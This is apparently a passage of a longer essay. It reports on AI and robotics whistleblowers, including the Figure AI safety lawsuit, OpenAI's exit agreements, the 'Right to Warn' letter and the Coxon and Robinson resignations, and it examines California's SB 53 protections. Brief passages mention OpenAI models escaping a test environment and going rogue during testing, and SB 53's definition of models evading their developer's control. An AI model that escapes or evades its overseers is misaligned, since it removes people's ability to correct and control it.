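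Altman was also among those who resisted Musk's demand for control. He told the court about a "particularly hair-raising moment" when Musk suggested that his control might pass to his children. He also testified that the founders started OpenAI partly because they believed AGI could not be left in one person's hands, "no matter how good their intents are". If he meant it, his own honesty is not a sufficient safeguard either, and somebody has to be able to dismiss him. The only board that tried had to reinstate him within a week.

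## A safety engineer's dispute with Figure AI

Robert Gruendel was head of product safety at Figure AI, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, for under eleven months. He is suing the company for firing him. He says that Figure's robots could fracture a person's skull, that the company neglected the danger, and that it showed investors a safety plan and then dropped much of it. His concerns are about conduct, and he does not claim that Figure's founder and chief executive, Brett Adcock, wants to rule anyone.

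The case belongs with the others because Gruendel says he wrote to the founder himself, more than once, to tell him how badly the robot could hurt someone. By contrast, Urmson complained about Levandowski to human resources, and Sutskever took care that Altman would not see his memos. An engineer at Figure who worried about what the founder wanted robots for would probably also have to write to him directly, with much less evidence.

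Gruendel filed his complaint on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). Nearly everything in it about events inside Figure is an allegation. Figure agrees that it dismissed him but calls his claims "falsehoods", and by early December 2026 no trial had tested them, according to Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026). However, the complaint quotes workplace messages and a pay review. Figure should have the originals, so it would have been foolish to invent them.

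### The first months

Figure offered Gruendel the job in August 2024. He had more than 20 years of experience, some of it at Amazon. He says executives told him that safety was a top priority. He formally started on 7 October, according to *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), a blog post based on the filing.

The engineer alleges that in his first week he found Figure had no formal safety procedures, no system for reporting incidents and no process for assessing the risks of its robots. The only other person responsible for workers' safety was an outside contractor whose experience was in chip manufacturing. Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* reports these details and quotes the complaint at length.

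According to Gruendel, Adcock and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, approved his roadmap for making the robots safe early on, but told him that they disliked written product requirements, the documents that state what a machine must and must not do. He says he replied that this was abnormal in machinery safety and that it worried him. The dislike could have an innocent reason, since a young company may change its design so often that the documents are always out of date. But without written requirements, a safety engineer cannot show that a robot has failed to meet them, and has to win the same argument again for every new version.

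At the start of 2025, Adcock allegedly asked Gruendel "what it would take to put Figure robots in the home". Robots are harder to make safe in homes than in factories, because nobody can fence them off or rely on small children to keep away. Gruendel wrote a second roadmap focused on detecting nearby objects and not hitting people or other living things, according to 周 (2026), in *390亿美元，全球具身智能顶流Figure的三重泡沫*, an article that draws on a Forbes profile of Adcock. Gruendel says he circulated the roadmap inside the company and held a meeting about it, which Adcock skipped. He then sent Adcock a shorter version and got no answer.

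Some of Gruendel's proposals may never have reached Adcock. The vice president of commercial allegedly told Gruendel that staff would not carry out his safety requirements because Adcock "would shoot us if we did it". This was only one executive's guess about how Adcock would react. If the guess was wrong, Figure went without precautions that Adcock might have accepted.

### The force tests

In July 2025, Gruendel tested how hard a Figure 02, the robot model the company was then using, could hit. According to the complaint, it moved at "super-human speed" and produced a force "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain". Gruendel calculated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull.

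A pain threshold is the point at which contact begins to hurt, far below the force that breaks a bone, so the figure for pain sounds worse than it is. Researchers find the threshold by pressing or striking volunteers with gradually increasing force and stopping at the first slight pain. Gruendel probably took his from ISO/TS 15066, an international specification for robots that work beside people, which sets limits for each part of the body on this basis. A robot that can exceed the limit twentyfold still should not touch anyone at full speed. Its maker has to keep people away from it, slow it down near them, or make it stop before it reaches them, which is roughly what Gruendel was asking for.

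The skull figure is more alarming than the pain figure but less certain, because nobody can test it on volunteers and the force that breaks a skull depends on where the blow lands and how small the striking surface is. Together, the two ratios imply that Gruendel put the fracture force at less than ten times the pain threshold. Figure's experts could reasonably ask which pain threshold he used. People can take more force in a quick impact than when squeezed, so comparing a blow with the threshold for squeezing would make the multiple look larger.

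The test also measured what the robot could do, which may be more than its software normally allows. Many factory machines could kill a person but rarely do, because fences keep people away from them. The dispute is therefore more about whether Figure adequately protected its staff than about the robot's strength. Gruendel alleges that employees worked close to the robots without barriers, proper training or a reliable way to stop them.

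### The last five weeks

The day after the impact test, the vice president of growth told Gruendel he was getting a raise of $10,000 a year. The accompanying note praised his "continued growth and impact at Figure" and his "positive mindset". According to the blog post, this review took place on 29 July.

Gruendel then warned Adcock on Slack that the robot could inflict "severe permanent injury on humans". He says Adcock did not reply. He next told Edelberg that Figure needed to take "immediate action to distance personnel from the robots".

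He was also worried that near misses were going unrecorded. In the incident he describes in most detail, a robot malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee who was standing next to the robot. The punch left a gash a quarter of an inch deep in the stainless-steel door. In another, a robot allegedly came within two feet of kicking someone in the head. If the account of the refrigerator is accurate, it matters more than the test, because it means that a robot could strike hard without being told to. It may be possible to check the account, since staff would probably remember the punch and Figure may still have the door.

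Gruendel put much of his remaining effort into an emergency stop, a button that halts the robot at once. He wanted Figure to have the system certified, and says that the company cooperated for a while and then largely gave up. Figure could have had engineering reasons for changing course, because a robot arm bolted to the floor can simply stop when its power is cut, but a robot on two legs may fall on the person who pressed the button. Figure would have more trouble defending itself against his allegation, quoted by Futurism, that Edelberg had a safety feature removed in August because he "did not like the aesthetic appearance" of it.

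Gruendel says he had less and less authority from the middle of August. Figure fired him on 2 September, five weeks after the raise. The executive who dismissed him had also announced the raise.

### The safety plan and the investors

According to Notebookcheck, Gruendel says Figure asked him to prepare a safety roadmap for prospective investors. He says the investors liked it, and that the plan was "gutted" in the same month the investment round closed. The blog post names Edelberg as the person who cut it back. Gruendel told Figure's leaders that the change "could be interpreted as fraudulent".

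The blog post goes further and says the complaint accuses executives of defrauding investors. This seems too strong. Gruendel reportedly warned about how the change might look, and his three legal claims all concern his dismissal, according to DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a French law firm's summary of the case. Companies often revise plans, and showing a plan to an investor doesn't necessarily make it a promise. To decide whether Figure misled investors, a court would need to know what the company told them, whether they relied on it, and whether anyone already intended to cut the plan when Figure presented it.

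Figure announced the funding round in September 2025, at a valuation of $39 billion. Gruendel says he objected to the changes while he still worked there, so if he is right about the month, the round must have closed by the start of September. The closing documents and the successive versions of the plan would show whether he is right.

Some evidence from outside the lawsuit suggests that Figure has overstated its work. Adcock had spoken publicly of a fleet of robots operating at a BMW factory. According to 周, BMW said one robot worked there during the pilot, with a second on site to take over while the first recharged. In June 2026, Figure released a video of four robots at the factory, but BMW said only one of them had done the work. BMW also confirmed that Figure's robots had moved about 90,000 parts and helped to build tens of thousands of cars, so the achievement was real but smaller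 than it looked. This doesn't show that Figure misled investors about safety, but it makes the allegation a little easier to believe.

### Figure's answer

A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company had "terminated" Gruendel "for poor performance", and that his allegations were "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court". This broad denial leaves unclear which events Figure disputes. The company could accept that a robot punched a refrigerator and still argue that it fired Gruendel for poor performance.

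| Point | Status in late 2026 | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Figure dismissed Gruendel | Admitted | |
| It did so because of his warnings | Alleged; Figure says poor performance | Reviews and executives' messages from before 2 September 2025 |
| Figure had no formal safety procedures when he joined | Alleged | Company documents from October 2024 |
| The robot could fracture a skull | Alleged | The test data and his calculation |
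| A robot punched a refrigerator beside an employee | Alleged | The employee, the door, the robot's logs |
| Figure cut back the plan shown to investors | Alleged | Both versions of the plan |
| Adcock ignored his warnings | Alleged | Slack and email records |

The raise is a problem for Figure's explanation. A company may reward someone in July and find serious fault with him in August, but it would normally have a written record of the fault. Gruendel also says that when Figure fired him, it cited a "change in business direction" and did not mention his performance. Managers often give a bland reason to avoid an argument, so the difference does not prove that Figure made up the second reason, but Figure may have to explain why it gave two. The dates also help Gruendel, because California law presumes retaliation when an employer fires someone within 90 days of certain complaints, unless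 the employer can show otherwise.

The two sides may also be describing the same behaviour. Gruendel says colleagues treated his concerns as "obstacles". Figure's stated values included "Move Fast & Be Technically Fearless" and "aggressive optimism", and a manager who believed in them might sincerely rate an engineer badly for slowing everyone down. Gruendel may also have been difficult to work with, but his concerns about the robots could still be right.

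In its defense, Figure can cite a LinkedIn post from 30 June 2025 in which Gruendel wrote that the company's "safety-forward approach to product development consistently prioritizes the highest risks". By Gruendel's account, Adcock had ignored his plan for the home by then. But the post was about the robot's battery, which Gruendel believed was the safest of its kind on the market, and he wrote it before the July force tests. Employees also tend to be polite about their employers on LinkedIn. The post is decent evidence that Figure took one hazard seriously, but it is little evidence about the danger of being hit by the robot.

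Gruendel has money at stake, since he is seeking lost pay, damages for harm to his career, and punitive damages. His lawyer, Robert Ottinger, has said the case may be among the first whistleblower cases about the safety of humanoid robots.

### When the founder is the last person to ask

"We want to build an extremely flat org," Adcock said of Figure in 2025, according to OODA Loop, a technology news site. He added that there were no executive rooms and that he sat on the floor next to engineering. A flat structure helps an employee who has a warning, because no layer of managers can soften the message before it reaches the top. Gruendel could message Adcock, the chief executive, directly on Slack, but when Adcock did not answer, Gruendel had hardly anyone else to turn to.

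Figure has a board, but no account of the complaint mentions Gruendel approaching it, and doing so might not have helped him much. Forbes' *Meet The New AI Robot Billionaire* (2024) put Adcock's share of the company at about 50 percent. New investors have since bought in, but Forbes' October 2026 estimate of his fortune, $23 billion, suggests that he still owns a large part of the company. Directors who wanted to overrule him would probably have been in a much weaker position than OpenAI's directors were with Altman.

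If Gruendel's account is right, Adcock left the home roadmap unanswered and never had to reject it. Gruendel could have taken a refusal, with a date and perhaps a reason, to a director, but silence gave him no decision to appeal. Silence is also hard to interpret, because the person waiting for a reply can't tell whether a founder means to ignore a danger or is behind on messages. A rule that the chief executive must answer written safety warnings within a few days would at least distinguish the two.

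Gruendel had advantages that an engineer concerned about motives would lack. Safety was his job, he had test results, and a robot that nearly hits an employee is a matter for the state's workplace safety regulator. If he could not get an answer from Adcock, a colleague asking what the robots were ultimately for would have had little reason to expect one.

Figure has grown since Gruendel left. In November 2026, Adcock said that it had "well over a thousand" robots on a campus with 700 to 800 staff. Most of the robots are presumably the Figure 03, a newer model that the company unveiled a month after firing Gruendel, and his measurements may not apply to it. In September 2026, Figure reported that its software had completed 237 of 420 household tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes. That result measures whether a robot can finish a task, not how hard it would hit someone who got in the way, and Modern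 Robotics notes that nobody independent has tested any of the home demonstrations. Adcock says that Figure will sell to consumers only once the robots have proved safe and reliable, which he will decide himself unless Figure has changed how it works.

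## Exit agreements, open letters and public resignations

Gruendel's warnings to Figure are on record because he sued. Most worried staff resign without suing, and outsiders learn why only if the employees tell them. Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to promise never to criticise it.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Kelsey Piper revealed the terms of OpenAI's exit agreement in Vox on 17 May 2024. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led a team on controlling future AI, had resigned from the company that week. Departing staff received a lifelong non-disparagement agreement that forbade them to reveal it existed. If they refused to sign it, or signed and then broke it, they could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned.

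OpenAI threatened to take away pay that departing staff already had unless they agreed to stay silent, whereas companies often offer something extra for silence. In two cases Piper reviewed, OpenAI gave them seven days to sign. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance, refused to sign when he left in April 2024. The New York Times put his equity at about $1.7 million, and he estimated that it was about 85 percent of his family's wealth. He had left because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly around the time of AGI. This is close to a concern about motives, because it was a prediction about the company rather than a complaint about something specific it had done.

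Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Piper then published some of the documents. Jason Kwon had signed a letter telling leavers that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their equity. Brad Lightcap had signed the non-disparagement agreement. In April 2023, Altman himself had signed the incorporation papers of the company that held the equity. Those papers gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel former employees' equity or stop them selling it.

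Altman's signature proves that he approved the papers, but he may not have read the relevant passages. It is also unclear whether he had read the Microsoft clause that Amodei read aloud to him in 2019. But somebody at OpenAI was applying the policy on purpose, because Piper also had messages in which the company warned a departing employee who hesitated to sign that not signing could affect their equity. Kwon said his team had noticed the problem about a month before the story, and he took responsibility for the delay.

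Within a week of Piper's first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released people who had signed it, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them. *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* (Goldman, 2024) counted the leaks among several scandals that month, including news that OpenAI had not given Leike's team the computing power it had promised. Some employees later complained about the agreements to US securities regulators.

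Few of OpenAI's former staff criticised Altman in 2023, but the agreements meant they could lose a large amount of money by doing so, so their silence reveals little about whether they had complaints. A clause like this is also especially effective at suppressing concerns about a leader's motives. A former employee who reports a crime to the authorities has some legal protection whatever she has signed, but saying that she distrusts a leader's motives is simply disparagement.

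### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner, the source of the earlier published version of the countries plan, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he lost his job at OpenAI partly because he took a warning to the board. In 2023, he said, he wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. He showed it to colleagues and some of the leadership, then sent it to some board members after a serious security incident a few weeks later. Managers were unhappy, and human resources gave him a formal warning.

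OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for leaking. He says the leak was a document of safety and security ideas that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything he thought sensitive. He also says the company told him it was firing him, rather than just warning him, because of the security memo.

An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure. She also disputed his description of the company's security and said that OpenAI had dealt with the incident and told its board about it before he joined. Her account does not fit his chronology, unless they were referring to different incidents.

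Both accounts could be partly true. Sending an internal document outside without permission is a normal reason to dismiss someone, and managers already annoyed about the memo may have been less inclined to forgive it. The written warning and the record of the dismissal would help settle the matter, but neither is public. The memo raised a concern about the company's conduct in protecting its secrets, not about Altman's ambitions. But anyone at OpenAI who was thinking of writing to the board about Altman could have concluded from Aschenbrenner's dismissal that doing so was risky.

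### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen people published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI staff, including Kokotajlo. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who worked there and had previously been at Anthropic. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

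The signatories argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. They accused no individual leader of anything. They asked the companies to do four things:

1. Make no agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and never punish such criticism by touching someone's vested pay.
2. Set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
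3. Support a culture of open criticism, in which staff can also raise these concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after the other routes have failed.

OpenAI had largely met the first request before the letter appeared. Anthropic took longer. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms, and said Anthropic was removing them and would not enforce the old ones against people with safety concerns. Nanda then confirmed that he had signed such an agreement and that it had forbidden him to mention it. Google declined to comment on the letter, and outsiders cannot easily tell how many of the requests it accepts.

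OpenAI replied to the second request that it already had an anonymous hotline. The signatories wanted more, because a hotline that reports only to the company is not much use to someone concerned about the company's leader. OpenAI and Anthropic have since written fuller reporting policies.

A company needs more than a written policy to meet the third request, but its staff's behaviour gives some idea of whether it has met it. In July 2026, after OpenAI models escaped from a test environment, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and founders of Anthropic, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Staff at both companies can evidently say in public that the whole industry is moving too fast.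 That is much easier when the boss has signed the same letter, though, and nobody seems to have said publicly, while still employed there, that the boss wants too much power.

None of the companies agreed to the fourth request when the letter came out. They have a fair objection, since the employee would decide whether the other routes had failed, and information about a model's dangers could help people who want to cause harm with it. But without some such promise, an employee whose complaint goes unanswered has to choose between keeping quiet and risking her job.

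### Caitlin Kalinowski and the Pentagon

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March 2026 over the company's agreement to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. She wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal weapons that act without human authorisation were lines that deserved more deliberation than they got. OpenAI replied that the agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

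Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of robotics, resigned over military use of AI. She objected to a single decision and how quickly OpenAI had made it, and she made a point of saying that her resignation was "about principle, not people" and that she respected Altman. She may sound like the engineer from the dinner, but her case is relevant here mainly as an example of someone leaving over the use of AI without accusing the leader of bad motives. It is not evidence that Altman wants a robot army.

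### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI. "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." He had spent three years at the two companies, including four months at Anthropic, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

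Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). In his view, they believed they had to build the technology themselves because no rival would be as responsible. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) notes that he considered the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

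His complaint was therefore about strategy. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but expected that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pressing on. Musk used much the same reasoning in 2017, when he feared what Hassabis would do with AGI. A leader who thinks this way can end up in control of AGI without ever having wanted power for its own sake, so his emails would not reveal a secret ambition.

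Coxon came closest to accusing leaders of dishonesty when he wrote that executives admit in private to being afraid but choose milder words for reporters "to sound sensible". *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), quotes the remark. Coxon provided no documents to support the claim, but several colleagues soon backed his account of what insiders believed.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (getting AI systems to do what people intend) at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet to solve the problem for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee,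 the more concerned they are". A third researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". News reports mention no punishment for any of them.

Their agreement is good evidence of what Anthropic's staff believe, since they had nothing obvious to gain by annoying their employer. It is much weaker evidence that they are right about the danger. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, and many serious researchers give far lower ones.

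### How the companies and politicians answered

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately replied to the Associated Press (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*) or to Bloomberg. According to paddo, Anthropic later told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, while OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board the day after Coxon's posts, wrote that he expected people to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence without better alignment.

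Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further than his press office. On 12 September he argued that slowing down by even a year or two to do alignment research could greatly reduce the risk, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). The next day, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* quoted him as saying, "For too long the industry lied" about the risks. He told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to paddo.

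The two men still disagreed about the remedy. Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities might be necessary, according to CTech's *Gambling with our lives*, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. paddo sees Amodei's agreement as a way to stay in control, but there is little evidence for that motive. Amodei may believe that a ban would not work, or that a company that stopped alone would hand its lead to someone worse. But a chief executive who wanted control of AGI would probably say the same thing.

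Politicians mostly used the episode to promote ideas they already had. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, found dozens of members of Congress calling for action. Representative Ted Lieu promoted his bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. They introduced it that month, but it has not become law. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon with getting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to support the same bill.

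House Republican leaders showed no sign of urgency, and the House was due to sit for only four more days before the midterm elections. Donald Trump called the dangers of AI a "hoax", although more than a dozen Republican lawmakers said they took them seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, told Solender "I think he's wrong" about Coxon, and said that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

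None of these proposals, as reported, addressed who inside a company should control its AI. A kill switch might stop a runaway system, but it would do little to stop a chief executive, particularly one who controls the switch, from giving bad orders to a system that follows them.

### David Robinson's nuclear comparison

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned a few weeks after Coxon and explained why in an essay in The Atlantic, summarised in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Robinson thought OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", but that this no longer worked as AI grew more capable. He pointed to the company's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. He described his former colleagues as smart people who try to make good choices, but said the company was "failing to achieve the level of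 care that I believe is needed" as it rushed from launch to launch.

Robinson's complaint was about how OpenAI works, and he does not seem to have questioned anyone's motives. He proposed running AI laboratories more like nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that no single human mistake could cause a disaster. He wrote that AI companies do not know how to do this, "but other people do".

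OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. The same week, it shelved the launch of a model that had failed the company's safety tests. Robinson's critics could cite that decision as evidence of care. He could reply that the operator of a well-run nuclear plant finds such problems much earlier.

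The comparison has limits. Engineers understand how a reactor can fail much better than anyone understands how a new AI model can, so they know where to put the backups. A nuclear operator also answers to a regulator that can shut the plant. Still, a system built to survive one person's mistake could also protect against one person's bad intentions, provided that the leader can't switch off the safeguards himself. If releasing a model or sending a command to a fleet of robots takes several people's approval, any one person's motives matter less. Robinson was worried about accidents, but his proposal would probably do more to guard against a would-be dictator than most of the warnings about one.

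### Whether warnings are publicity

Sceptics have long suspected that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound all-powerful. The suspicion had some basis in September, because Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Some people saw Hubinger's post as "fear marketing".

Coxon denied that his warning was a marketing stunt, and his finances support his denial. He left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. He kept his OpenAI equity, but he had just accused OpenAI of recklessness too. Hubinger's warning that his employer had no plan for controlling its main product was also unlikely to persuade investors to buy shares. Amodei had answered the general charge in August, saying the fair criticism was that AI companies had not yet delivered on their promises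 to benefit the world, "instead of all this stuff about messaging and marketing" (Fortune, 2026).

According to paddo, The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive about Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, so he had evidently talked to the press in advance. That is sensible for anyone who gives up a job to deliver a warning, and the warning can still be sincere, but it means the size of the audience is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days. Leike's resignation post in 2024, which complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", had about 6 million, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million. Lichtenberg's explanation is that by September most Americans had turned against data centres, and that a popular belief can spread because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is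 true.

The objection that warnings help a rival is harder to dismiss. The investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, argued that a regulator for AI would "handicap the U.S. relative to China". Rival companies can benefit more directly. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI, and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman followed that summer. If worried researchers create difficulties only for the companies that tolerate them, companies that don't tolerate them gain an advantage. Coxon avoided part of this problem by criticising both of his employers and leaving the industry.

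If staff fully accepted the objection that criticizing their company helps worse competitors, they could never warn the public about any AI company. Criticism of a company always helps its competitors a little, and every AI company can name a competitor it considers worse.

### What leaving costs

Resignations remove people who might have restrained the company. In August 2024, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety researchers had left. When Leike left, OpenAI dissolved the team he had led, and in February 2026 it disbanded what seems to have been that team's successor, according to Gizmodo. The people who worry most about safety are the most likely to leave over it, so resignations tend to leave behind a staff that worries less. However, Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in May 2024, pointed out that many colleagues who worked on policy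 and ethics had stayed.

On the other hand, inside access is useful only if an employee can do something with it. Leike's team did not receive the computing power OpenAI had promised it, so he might have achieved little by staying except to reassure outsiders that somebody was looking after safety. An employee in that position can reasonably think that staying does more harm than good.

Threatening to resign usually gives staff more power than resigning does. OpenAI's staff got their way over both the countries plan and Altman's dismissal when they could still withhold their labour. A single researcher who has already left can offer only information, which is more effective when it is specific. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign and Piper's documents led OpenAI to change its exit papers within a week, because managers could not defend a particular clause once people had read it. Coxon reached far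 more people with a much broader complaint, but it is hard to name anything the companies did because of him. Pachocki had called for a slowdown before Coxon resigned, and Amodei may well have been planning to do the same.

Employees who leave early also learn less. Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity, which makes him easier to believe, but after four months there he could describe the company's mood better than he could describe any decision by its leaders. Joshua Achiam, who stayed at OpenAI after his argument with Musk, could tell a court years later what he had heard Musk say, though by then he also had a large stake in the company.

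## What the law protects when staff report a leader

In most of the United States, an employer can fire someone for any reason that no law forbids, so an employee who reports a leader can lose her job unless a law protects the report. Whistleblower laws protect only certain reports, nearly always reports that the company has broken a law or is creating a danger of a kind the law defines. A leader's ambition to control the world with robots is not illegal, and it is not a danger of that kind. If the engineer from the dinner emailed human resources about her boss's remark and he fired her the next morning, she would probably have no claim under any whistleblower law, even if he admitted saying it.

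Most whistleblower laws protect a worker who had reasonable grounds for her report, even if an investigation later clears the company. An engineer who reasonably but wrongly suspects fraud is therefore protected, but she is not if she reports only her boss's intentions, even if she has read them correctly. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a similar gap for dangers. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help the people who signed the "Right to Warn" letter, because the risks they feared were not illegal yet.

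### California's general rule and SB 53

California's general rule, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects employees who tell the authorities or a superior about what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of the law. It also protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity. The state's attorney general runs a hotline for such reports. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the hotline also takes calls about companies that breach their duties to shareholders, investors or employees.

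The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, added a second rule for AI. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. Most of SB 53 requires AI companies to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Its whistleblower section goes further than section 1102.5 because it also protects employees who report a danger that breaks no law. However, the employer, the employee and the danger must all fit narrow definitions.

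Under SB 53, the employer must be a frontier developer, meaning a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The law does not cover a robot maker that trains smaller models. The employee must be responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, might not have qualified. Section 1102.5 still protects other employees who report a breach of SB 53, but not those who report a danger that breaks no law.

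The danger must be "specific and substantial" and must come from a catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
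- evade the control of its developer or user

These definitions fit an AI that escapes or helps a stranger build a weapon, but they are a very poor fit for a leader who seizes power. If a chief executive orders ten thousand robots to attack a parliament, the robots are under human oversight, because he is overseeing them, and they have not evaded their developer. A lawyer could argue that robots which stop obeying their owners have evaded their users, but the phrase seems to refer to models that escape control on their own. The examples in a guide from CEB (2026), a publisher for California lawyers, also involve systems acting on their own. One system running a power grid threatens to overload the transformers, and another bypasses its safety protocols.

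A covered employee can also report a breach of the company's other duties under SB 53, and this may be more useful against a leader. For example, the company must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A chief executive who knowingly tells the public that a dangerous model is harmless has probably put the company in breach.

Protected reports can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or a covered colleague who can investigate, but not to the press. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with officers and directors at least quarterly.

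SB 53 does not require a company to share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing. This exception comes closer than any other part of the law to solving the problem of a complaint about the chief executive, but it does not forbid anyone to show him the report, and the staff who run the reporting channel probably work for him. The company must still show the report to the other directors within about three months, and the employee does not have to approach them herself.

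The remedies are fairly strong. An employee who sues must show that her report probably contributed to her punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have treated her the same way without the report. A judge can grant temporary relief while the case continues, must consider whether the company's behaviour is frightening other staff into silence, and can award legal fees if the employee wins. SB 53's fines of up to $1 million apply to breaches of its publishing and reporting duties, not to retaliation.

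It is less clear what a report would achieve. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the state office that receives companies' incident reports has no clear power to make those companies change their behaviour. The attorney general can pass employees' reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. The public cannot obtain these reports through a records request, but from January 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymised summary of them each year.

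### The first lawsuits

Nobody seems to have sued under SB 53's whistleblower section by early December 2026. The closest case is from Devin Kim, an early engineer at Musk's company xAI, who sued xAI and its owner, SpaceX, in June. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim says the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba abruptly fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present to the leadership on AI safety. Kim says that Musk expected proper safety testing and that Ba ignored the instruction. He does not accuse Musk of blocking his work. The companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

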